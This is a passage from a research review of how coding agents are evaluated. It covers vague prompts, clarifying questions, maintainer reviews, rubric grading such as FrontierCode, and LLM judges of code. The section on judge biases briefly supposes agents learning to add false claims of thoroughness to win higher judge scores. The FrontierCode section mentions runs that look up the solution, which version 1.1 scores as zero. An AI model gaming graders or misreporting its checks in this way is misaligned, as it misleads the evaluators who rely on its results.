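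Siddiq and colleagues also read 371 publicly shared conversations in which developers asked ChatGPT for Python or Java code. They found formal flaws in the prompts of 198 conversations, a smaller share than in the benchmarks. But ChatGPT misunderstood an unclear description in 57 conversations (15%), and 51 (14%) lacked necessary context, such as a description of related classes. Real prompts were much more likely than benchmark prompts to lack such context.

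### Issues rewritten as casual requests

Kim and colleagues measured how much such omissions lower performance on tasks that involve whole repositories. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences of each prompt by the information they contain, such as the problem, the desired behaviour or the steps to reproduce a bug. The model then reworded them casually, keeping any code, error messages and file paths. About three quarters of the final requests state only the problem, and the rest add only minor details.

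Seven models solved an average of 46.8% of the tasks with the original prompts and 40.4% with the casual ones. Every model did worse with the casual prompts, by 4.0 to 8.0 points. The loss was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points on average) than for new features (3.7). The ranking also changed somewhat, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second.

To find the cause, the researchers gave four of the models versions of the prompts with one kind of information removed at a time. Casual wording alone made no significant difference. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and other extras lowered scores by only 1.8 points on average, but removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0. For new features, the most useful addition was the reason for the request, though only one of the four models did significantly worse without it.

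In the library program, a user might report that "the receipt charged me $12 for one book" without saying that the fee should stop at $10. Part of the 8-point loss may therefore come from details the agent had to guess.

An earlier study, *Saving SWE-Bench*, also turned issues into requests modelled on real ones. Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of the prompt at once, so it can't show which mattered. Their own results may not apply to the strongest models, since they tested none of the leading systems of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Contamination could also make the measured drop too small, because a model that has memorized a public project's fix depends less on the prompt than it would in private code.

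### Incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory prompts

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, deliberately damaged the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP. GPT-4 rewrote each description in three ways: it left out a requirement, made the wording ambiguous or added a contradiction. Five researchers checked the results, and the original tests stayed in place. These are the pass@1 scores of the four largest models on HumanEval:

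| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3% | 48.8% | 44.5% | 9.1% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 4.9% |

These drops are much larger than those for casual requests. A small function has no surrounding project where the model could look for the missing detail, and the researchers chose details that mattered.

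Many of the failures reflect the changed prompt more than the model's ability. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. Given the prompt without the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. This is a sensible reading of the incomplete prompt, but it doesn't fit tests written for the original. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), which uses similar variants of MBPP, describes the incomplete prompts as allowing several valid implementations. Scores for contradictory prompts are even less informative, because the best response would be to point out the contradiction, and the tests would count that as a failure.

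Larbi and colleagues therefore checked whether models notice the flaws by asking them to label 300 original and 300 damaged descriptions as clear or unclear. The best correlation score on HumanEval was 0.47, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect labels. This corresponds to about 73% correct labels if a model mislabels clear and unclear descriptions equally often. The models are old, and judging whether a prompt is clear when asked is easier than noticing a gap while writing code.

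### Whether models ask, and what the answers recover

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in three settings. In the first, the agent received the full issue. In the second, it received a short summary without most of the technical details. In the third, it received the summary but had to question a simulated user, a language model given the full issue.

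Answers to their questions helped every model, but none did as well as with the full issue. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with the full issue. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages don't measure how much of the loss the answers recovered, because the models also solved some tasks from the summary alone. The simulated user could also tell agents which files needed changing, which an issue often doesn't mention. Depending on the model, agents obtained this information in 9% to 31% of tasks.

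When asking was optional, most models were bad at judging whether they needed to. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries when told only that it could ask if something was unclear. When it was told that questions were critical to success, this fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. Under the same instructions, Llama asked about 93% of the full issues, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked about anything.

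*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turned the same 500 tasks into conversations. The agent starts with a paraphrase of the issue's title, and a simulated user knows the full issue but not the fix. GPT-5-mini solved 34.3% of the tasks with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, which rarely asked for information. It solved 54.2% with a version of OpenHands designed to ask questions, and 58.8% with King and Flanigan's own agent, which lists the details it needs and marks those it doesn't know. GPT-5 improved from 47.5% to 58.0%. The model and its tools were the same each time, so this is good evidence that many of the original failures happened because the agent didn't ask for information.

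Newer models still need this kind of prompting. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on models including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that models often fail to ask necessary questions when left to decide whether to ask. King and Flanigan cite research in which agents in real sessions asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time, while users corrected or rejected their work 44% of the time.

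The choice of question also matters. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), the task is to write code to "organize" a list. A GPT-5 model asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. CodeLlama-70B sorted the items by ID without asking. A third model asked about the structure of the items and the handling of IDs before asking about the sorting order. Some agents can avoid such preliminary questions by reading the code first. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 did this and asked roughly four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six and obtained only slightly more information.

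### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Users often don't state everything they want until they see a first version. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn. Average performance across code and other kinds of tasks fell from 90% to 65%, although the pieces together contained the same information.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, did something similar with 75 repository tasks. Their simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements until the agent has received them all. They modelled this user on experienced developers in *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, who write short messages and care about exact details. For comparison, they also tried a neutral user who explains the requirements when the agent asks. The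 table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with Claude Opus 4.7 playing both users:

| Model | Full specification | Neutral user | Demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 |

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the drop to requirements arriving gradually. But for the two best models, most of the drop already appears with the neutral user, who in the printed example gives a long specification in the first message. A simulated user may lose exact names or values from the specification, and the tests may depend on them. With only 75 tasks, differences of a few points could also be due to chance. Opus 4.8 scored 30.7% instead of 22.7% when GPT-5.5 played the demanding user.

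A language model's review of 287 failed attempts suggests that agents also had real difficulties. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the causes it identified. About 12% were faults in the benchmark, because the simulated user had never mentioned a necessary requirement.

### Fair tests for vague prompts

A vague prompt is realistic, but a fixed set of tests may reject a reasonable answer to it. A full specification prevents this but also does part of the programmer's work, since finding out what people want is a large part of programming. SWE-bench Verified was designed to exclude vague issues so that scoring would be fairer. King and Flanigan report that 39% of the issues OpenAI's reviewers checked were vague.

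Two benchmarks for new features handle the problem differently, according to *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026). FEA-Bench includes the signatures and docstrings of the new functions in the prompt so that its tests can call them. This is fair, but it makes design decisions for the model. FeatBench omits these hints and uses only changes that neither add nor delete functions. The model then can't fail by choosing a different name for a new function, but the benchmark leaves out every feature that requires a new function. Neither method helps if the prompt omits a value such as the 25-cent rate.

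*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) hides such details but lets the model ask for them. People remove or obscure three to five critical pieces of information in each task and list them. The agent gets a hidden detail only if it asks a question that directly targets it. The software tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro and were chosen because top models solve them about 85% of the time within three attempts when they have all the information. Most failures once details are hidden should therefore come from the missing information.

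This seems the best compromise so far, because the prompt stays incomplete and the tests require only what the agent could have learned. It still rewards asking questions more than good judgement. If a request doesn't say where on the receipt the fee should go, a sensible programmer might choose a place and mention it, and users would probably prefer that to another question. A benchmark in which every gap is critical can't measure whether a model can distinguish critical gaps from minor ones.

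Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people. They also found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which missing information affects success and which questions users can answer.

Recorded sessions provide more natural requests. *SWE-Together* (2026) built 109 tasks from 11,260 real sessions, choosing those with clear goals and checkable results. A simulated user keeps the original user's intentions and gives the agent feedback when it needs it. Stronger agents generally solved more tasks and needed fewer corrections. Counting corrections is useful because two agents can produce the same working code but require very different amounts of effort from the user.

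Recorded user replies respond to what the original agent did, so they may not suit an agent that acts differently. According to *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), SWE-Together adjusts the timing of the recorded messages but keeps their content and order. SWE-WhatIf instead generates new replies that fit the new agent's work, but these depend on a model's interpretation of what the original user wanted.

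## Grading by reviewers, rubrics and language models

In most software projects, a person reads a change before merging it, even if it passes every test. A maintainer might reject a late-fee patch that charges the right amount if it duplicates the existing `days_late` function or rewrites unrelated files. Some benchmarks therefore have maintainers review the code or write grading criteria in advance. Others have a language model judge the code.

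### METR's study of maintainers

The most direct comparison of test results with maintainers' reviews is a study that METR published in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the 31 that had failed were used for a separate check. The agents used five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

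METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it was at the time of the issue. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, as they would in real life, without being told whether a person or a model had written it. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier to pass than a real one.

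Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with an accepted patch}}{0.68}$$

A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks therefore gets 50%. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected.

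After adjustment for maintainers' inconsistency, their scores were on average 24.2 points below the test-based scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even with the adjustment.

The baseline is weak because it rests on only 47 patches. If maintainers would accept 58% or 78% of such human patches, the gap would be about 19 or 28 points. Some reviewers may also have recognised patches that their project had merged, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too large. But a gap of 19 points would still be substantial. METR also repeated the analysis counting a patch as good if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and got very similar results, so minor quibbles don't explain the gap.

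The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue, had bugs or broke other code. The tests had wrongly accepted these patches, like those that Wang and colleagues found by running more tests. Other patches worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests don't measure.

Reviewers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches had functional faults. Many Claude Opus 4 patches passed tests that earlier models' patches would have failed, and fell short only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models on quality.

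METR doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. All the agents ran in the same scaffold, and Sonnet 4.5, the newest model tested, is now far behind the best. The 24 points therefore describe agents from 2024 and 2025, not current ones.

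It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Maintainer-based scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test-based ones, but among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### How often tests reject good patches

METR assumes in its calculation that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. To check this, it showed them the 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues. They would have accepted a failing patch on only one issue (3.7%). This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

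Most of the difference comes from which tasks each group examined. OpenAI looked only at tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Unfair tests can make a model fail, so they are much more common among those tasks than in the benchmark overall.

The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks with flaws that could make a correct solution fail, while METR counted issues on which the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer wanted. METR's figure should be lower, since it excludes flawed tasks where the agent's patch had an ordinary bug or the maintainer turned down a correct patch because of its style.

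One issue in 27 is also very imprecise. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to about 19%, and METR's sample was not random, since the patches came from a pilot and a later check. OpenAI's audit is better evidence of how many tasks are unfair. METR's main result doesn't depend much on that number. If maintainers would have accepted one in ten of the failing patches, the gap between tests and maintainers would shrink from 24 points to about 18.

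### Maintainers' criteria in FrontierCode

METR's method requires maintainers to read every new patch, whereas in FrontierCode they write their criteria once and the benchmark applies them to any number of patches. Cognition released the first version in June 2026, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers took part, together spending over 40 hours on each task. They based the tasks on single pull requests, chains of several pull requests, and free-form requests.

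The prompt consists of a short task description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The agent has to infer everything else from the code, as a human contributor would.

FrontierCode grades patches with hidden tests and a rubric. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric covers whether the new behaviour is correct, existing features still work, the code builds cleanly and the patch follows the project's conventions. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse any patch that fails one. A patch passes if it meets all the blockers. It also gets a score, which is a weighted combination of the rubric's items, or zero if the patch fails a blocker.

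Here is how this could work for the library's late fee, with invented criteria and a simple weighted average:

| Criterion | Role | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four late days cost 100 cents | Blocker | Met | Met |
| The fee never exceeds $10 | Blocker | Met | Not met |
| The patch calls the existing `days_late` function | Weight 4 | Not met | Met |
| It adds a useful test for late returns | Weight 3 | Met | Met |
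| It leaves unrelated files alone | Weight 3 | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | **60%** | **0%** |

Patch B is tidier, but it could charge a reader $40 for one book. Patch A works but duplicates existing code, which tests that check only the fee wouldn't detect.

Models with very different results can have the same average score. A model that writes perfect patches for 30% of the tasks and fails a blocker on the rest averages 30%. A model that writes patches that earn half credit on 60% of the tasks and scores zero on the rest also averages 30%. Cognition therefore also reports the pass rate.

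Cognition runs each model on FrontierCode five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reports results from the level with the highest average. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, called Diamond. A FrontierCode score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That score must also be for Diamond, because the article has the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8.

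Version 1.1 distinguishes ordinary use of the internet from looking up the solution, and gives zero to runs that did the latter. Version 2.0 followed in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that it draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. All the models that Cognition lists for both versions scored lower on the new one:

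| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

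The eight models' scores spanned 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the highest score in its comparison.

Some of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, a prompt may report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a thorough agent is supposed to fix both. This resembles a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests check behaviour that the prompt doesn't mention, except that a FrontierCode agent should be able to infer the requirement from the prompt and the code. That distinction is reasonable, but someone has to decide what an agent could have inferred, and a longtime maintainer may find things obvious that a newcomer wouldn't.

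The standard may also be higher than the one these projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks found mistakes in the merged version. A human baseline like METR's would show how many ordinary contributors could meet the criteria and how far the model's score of 49.1% is from a competent human's.

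Cognition says that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions at an 81% lower rate than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere in the same announcement, the 81% refers to all scoring errors and to "other leading benchmarks", and the two versions can't both be precise. A large improvement is plausible, since OpenAI considers about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks broken. But Cognition made the comparison itself, and it has a commercial interest in how people compare coding agents because it sells one, Devin. Devin is also one of the scaffolds in which models run on FrontierCode.

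### How language models judge code

A language model can read thousands of patches at little cost and assess things that are hard to test, such as whether a comment is misleading. Its prompt usually contains the task, the code and some criteria, and may include the reference solution. Its output may be a yes-or-no verdict, a rating, or a choice between two answers.

ICE-Score, from 2023, has a language model rate code for qualities such as correctness and usefulness from the task description, without tests or a reference solution. Ghoummaid and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare these ratings with test results for HumanEval answers. ICE-Score agreed with the tests better than BLEU, which counts shared tokens, in Java (0.62 against 0.46), JavaScript (0.54 against 0.22) and C++ (0.51 against 0.14), but slightly worse in Python (0.34 against 0.36). These correlations are still far too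 low for ICE-Score to replace running the code.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models as judges on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it still often misjudged whether the code was correct. Giving the judge a reference solution doesn't necessarily help. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which has agents reproduce code from research papers, the judge relied on similarity to the reference solution and could therefore miss correct code written in a different way, a milder form of BLEU's weakness.

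Judges and tests can also rank models very differently, as they did in *DevBench*.

### Correct code that judges reject

In early 2026 the main worry was that language-model judges were too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty version of each short program, along with written requirements, and asked whether each version met them. The models rejected far more correct programs when the prompt also asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix than when it asked only for a verdict.

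Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the programs themselves. The table shows the share of supposedly correct programs that the models rejected:

| Models and programs | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original programs | 41.9% | 60.7% |
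| Farrag's six models, same programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, programs checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after further correction of the labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows differ mainly in the models, so newer models appear to be much better judges. The remaining drop comes largely from mistakes in the benchmark. Its version of MBPP defined the checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. Its 533 pairs of MBPP programs also covered only 91 tasks, so the same wrong label could count against a model several times. Even after the check with stronger tests, Farrag found defects in 79 programs labelled correct, so many of the models' supposed errors were correct reports of bugs that the benchmark had missed.

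The newer models accepted about 1% of faulty programs with either prompt. When they correctly rejected a program with the longer prompt, their fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of reviews overall and 85.1% on the two most thorough sets of tests. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that a function for the greatest common divisor kept calling itself with the same two numbers, and its fix corrected their order.

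False alarms still matter when most of the code is good. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs are faulty. At Farrag's final rates, a model using the longer prompt would catch nearly all 10 but also reject about five of the 90 correct programs, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong. Its fixes can also do harm, since 28.9% of the fixes for programs that Farrag still considered correct at the end failed the tests or didn't run.

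The final rates may be slightly too favourable because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected. Defects in programs they accepted would have gone unnoticed. The programs were also short and had complete requirements. Judging a change to a large project from a two-sentence request is harder, so these rates probably don't apply to benchmarks like FrontierCode.

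Showing the models what the program returned for the examples in the requirement reduced wrong rejections by only 1.5 points, and the effect nearly disappeared with the corrected labels. Test results can help more with larger changes. Farrag cites a study in which five of six models rejected fewer of a coding agent's acceptable patches when they saw the official test results, and two of them then judged every patch correctly.

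### Biases and human disagreement

Judges also react to features that don't affect how the code works. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) made superficial changes to code and measured the effect on several models' judgements. A claim in the code that it was correct had the strongest positive effect. Renaming variables shifted the results by 4.3 percentage points on average, usually in the code's favour. A cue that the author had little authority shifted them by 5.6 points, almost always against the code. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to these changes.

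When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the result. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found this effect in models predicting which code developers would prefer. The gap between overall accuracy and a measure that takes order into account was 8% to 24% for general models and 10% to 45% for models trained as judges. A benchmark can reduce this problem by presenting each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

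These biases could distort a ranking if models differ in style. A model that ends every answer by claiming to have checked everything might score a few points higher than one that doesn't. An agent trained to get high scores from a judge could learn to add such claims, which would have no effect on unit test results.

A judge's accuracy is harder to measure when people disagree about the right answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three collections of human ratings, covering code summaries, descriptions of changes and code readability. Nine students rated the readability of 124 Java methods, and their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Six people rated how well each of 400 descriptions captured a change, and all six gave the same rating to only 8.5% of the descriptions.

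Researchers usually compare a judge with the median of the human ratings. A median is less erratic than any one person's rating, so this makes the judge look better than people whom the researchers compare only with one another. He and colleagues used a fairer comparison:

$$\text{gap} = \text{agreement(one person, median of the others)} - \text{agreement(judge, median of all)}$$

A language model's judgments of readability can be tested by comparing its agreement with a group of people to a typical member's agreement with the rest of the group, calculated by taking each person in turn. A positive gap means that the model agrees with the group less than a typical member does. The best judge from each original study had a positive gap overall, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. Judging of correctness, by contrast, has improved greatly, perhaps because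 a program has definite right and wrong outputs and readability doesn't. A language model is therefore safer for rubric items with a factual answer, such as whether a patch calls an existing function, than for items such as whether the code is elegant.

### Quality over successive changes

Reviewers object to duplicated or tangled code mainly because it makes later changes harder. A benchmark with a single change per task can't measure that effect. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents extend their own code instead. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches for patterns in the structure of code, and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote its first version only for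 Python may have to rewrite much of it.

At each checkpoint, the agent sees the new specification and its earlier code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent makes all the design decisions and has to build on them at later checkpoints.

Besides running tests, the benchmark calculates two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in overly complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. Each function has a mass:

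$$\text{mass} = \text{CC} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with CC above 10}}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

Suppose the `late_fee` function has grown to 49 lines with a CC of 12, so its mass is 12 × 7 = 84. If the library program's other functions are simple and have a total mass of 36, erosion is 84/120 = 0.70. Splitting `late_fee` into three functions with a CC of 5 each would reduce erosion to zero. That would often be an improvement, but an arbitrary split into functions with the same CCs would also reduce erosion to zero.

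None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. This score includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests new to each checkpoint were counted.

Erosion increased during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and handled seven options with nearly identical blocks of code.

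The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Erosion also increased over time in 53% of the human projects. The erosion comparison is somewhat unfair because the agents' programs were new and small, and in a small program one complicated function makes up a large share of the total. The difference in verbosity is harder to dismiss, because only 18 of the 473 projects were as verbose as the agents' average.

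A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the model passed all tests at only 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8% without the prompt. The code started out better but, in most cases, still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

There is little evidence so far that this erosion causes failures. Its correlation was −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint and 0.167 with the cost of that checkpoint. The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). The harm may take longer than eight checkpoints to appear, or agents may handle tangled code better than people do. For now, a high erosion score is better evidence that a human reviewer would dislike the code than that the software will break.

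*Beyond Isolated Tasks* applies the same idea to existing projects. Its benchmark, SWE-STEP, has 168 tasks made from 963 successive pull requests in six Python projects. Testing each change separately, as SWE-bench does, overstated the agents' ability by up to 20 percentage points because it hid the effects of earlier mistakes. Agents also made the code more complex than human developers did, even when their changes passed the tests.

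### Cost, taste and life after merging

Human review is expensive, so the samples are small. METR's study covers 95 tasks, and Diamond has only 50, so complete success on one more task adds two points to the score. Experts can write a rubric once and have it used to grade many models, but they have to anticipate solutions they haven't seen. A maintainer who reads the patch itself can recognise an unexpected design as better than the reference solution.

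Review scores also depend on the individual reviewers' taste. In METR's study, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer. FrontierCode covers more projects, which should even out some of these differences in its average score, but a company with its own conventions may still get a different ranking. METR adds that maintainers' standards could change as agents write and review more of the code.

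Programmers in the study by Dibia and colleagues also valued code that failed tests when it needed only a small correction. A single decision to accept or refuse a patch doesn't capture that value. METR's maintainers also estimated how long a review took them and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. Those estimates reflect what a project gains from an agent better than an acceptance rate does, because a flawed patch can still save a day of work, and checking a perfect patch can take longer than writing it.

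Neither METR nor FrontierCode tracks how patches hold up after they are graded. METR's maintainers only said which patches they would have merged, and FrontierCode scores patches without merging them into the real project. An accepted patch might cause a fault a month later, or the maintainers might have to undo it when they add the next feature. Finding out would require merging agents' patches and comparing, over many months, the repairs they need with the repairs human patches need. By then, newer models would have replaced the ones that wrote the patches.
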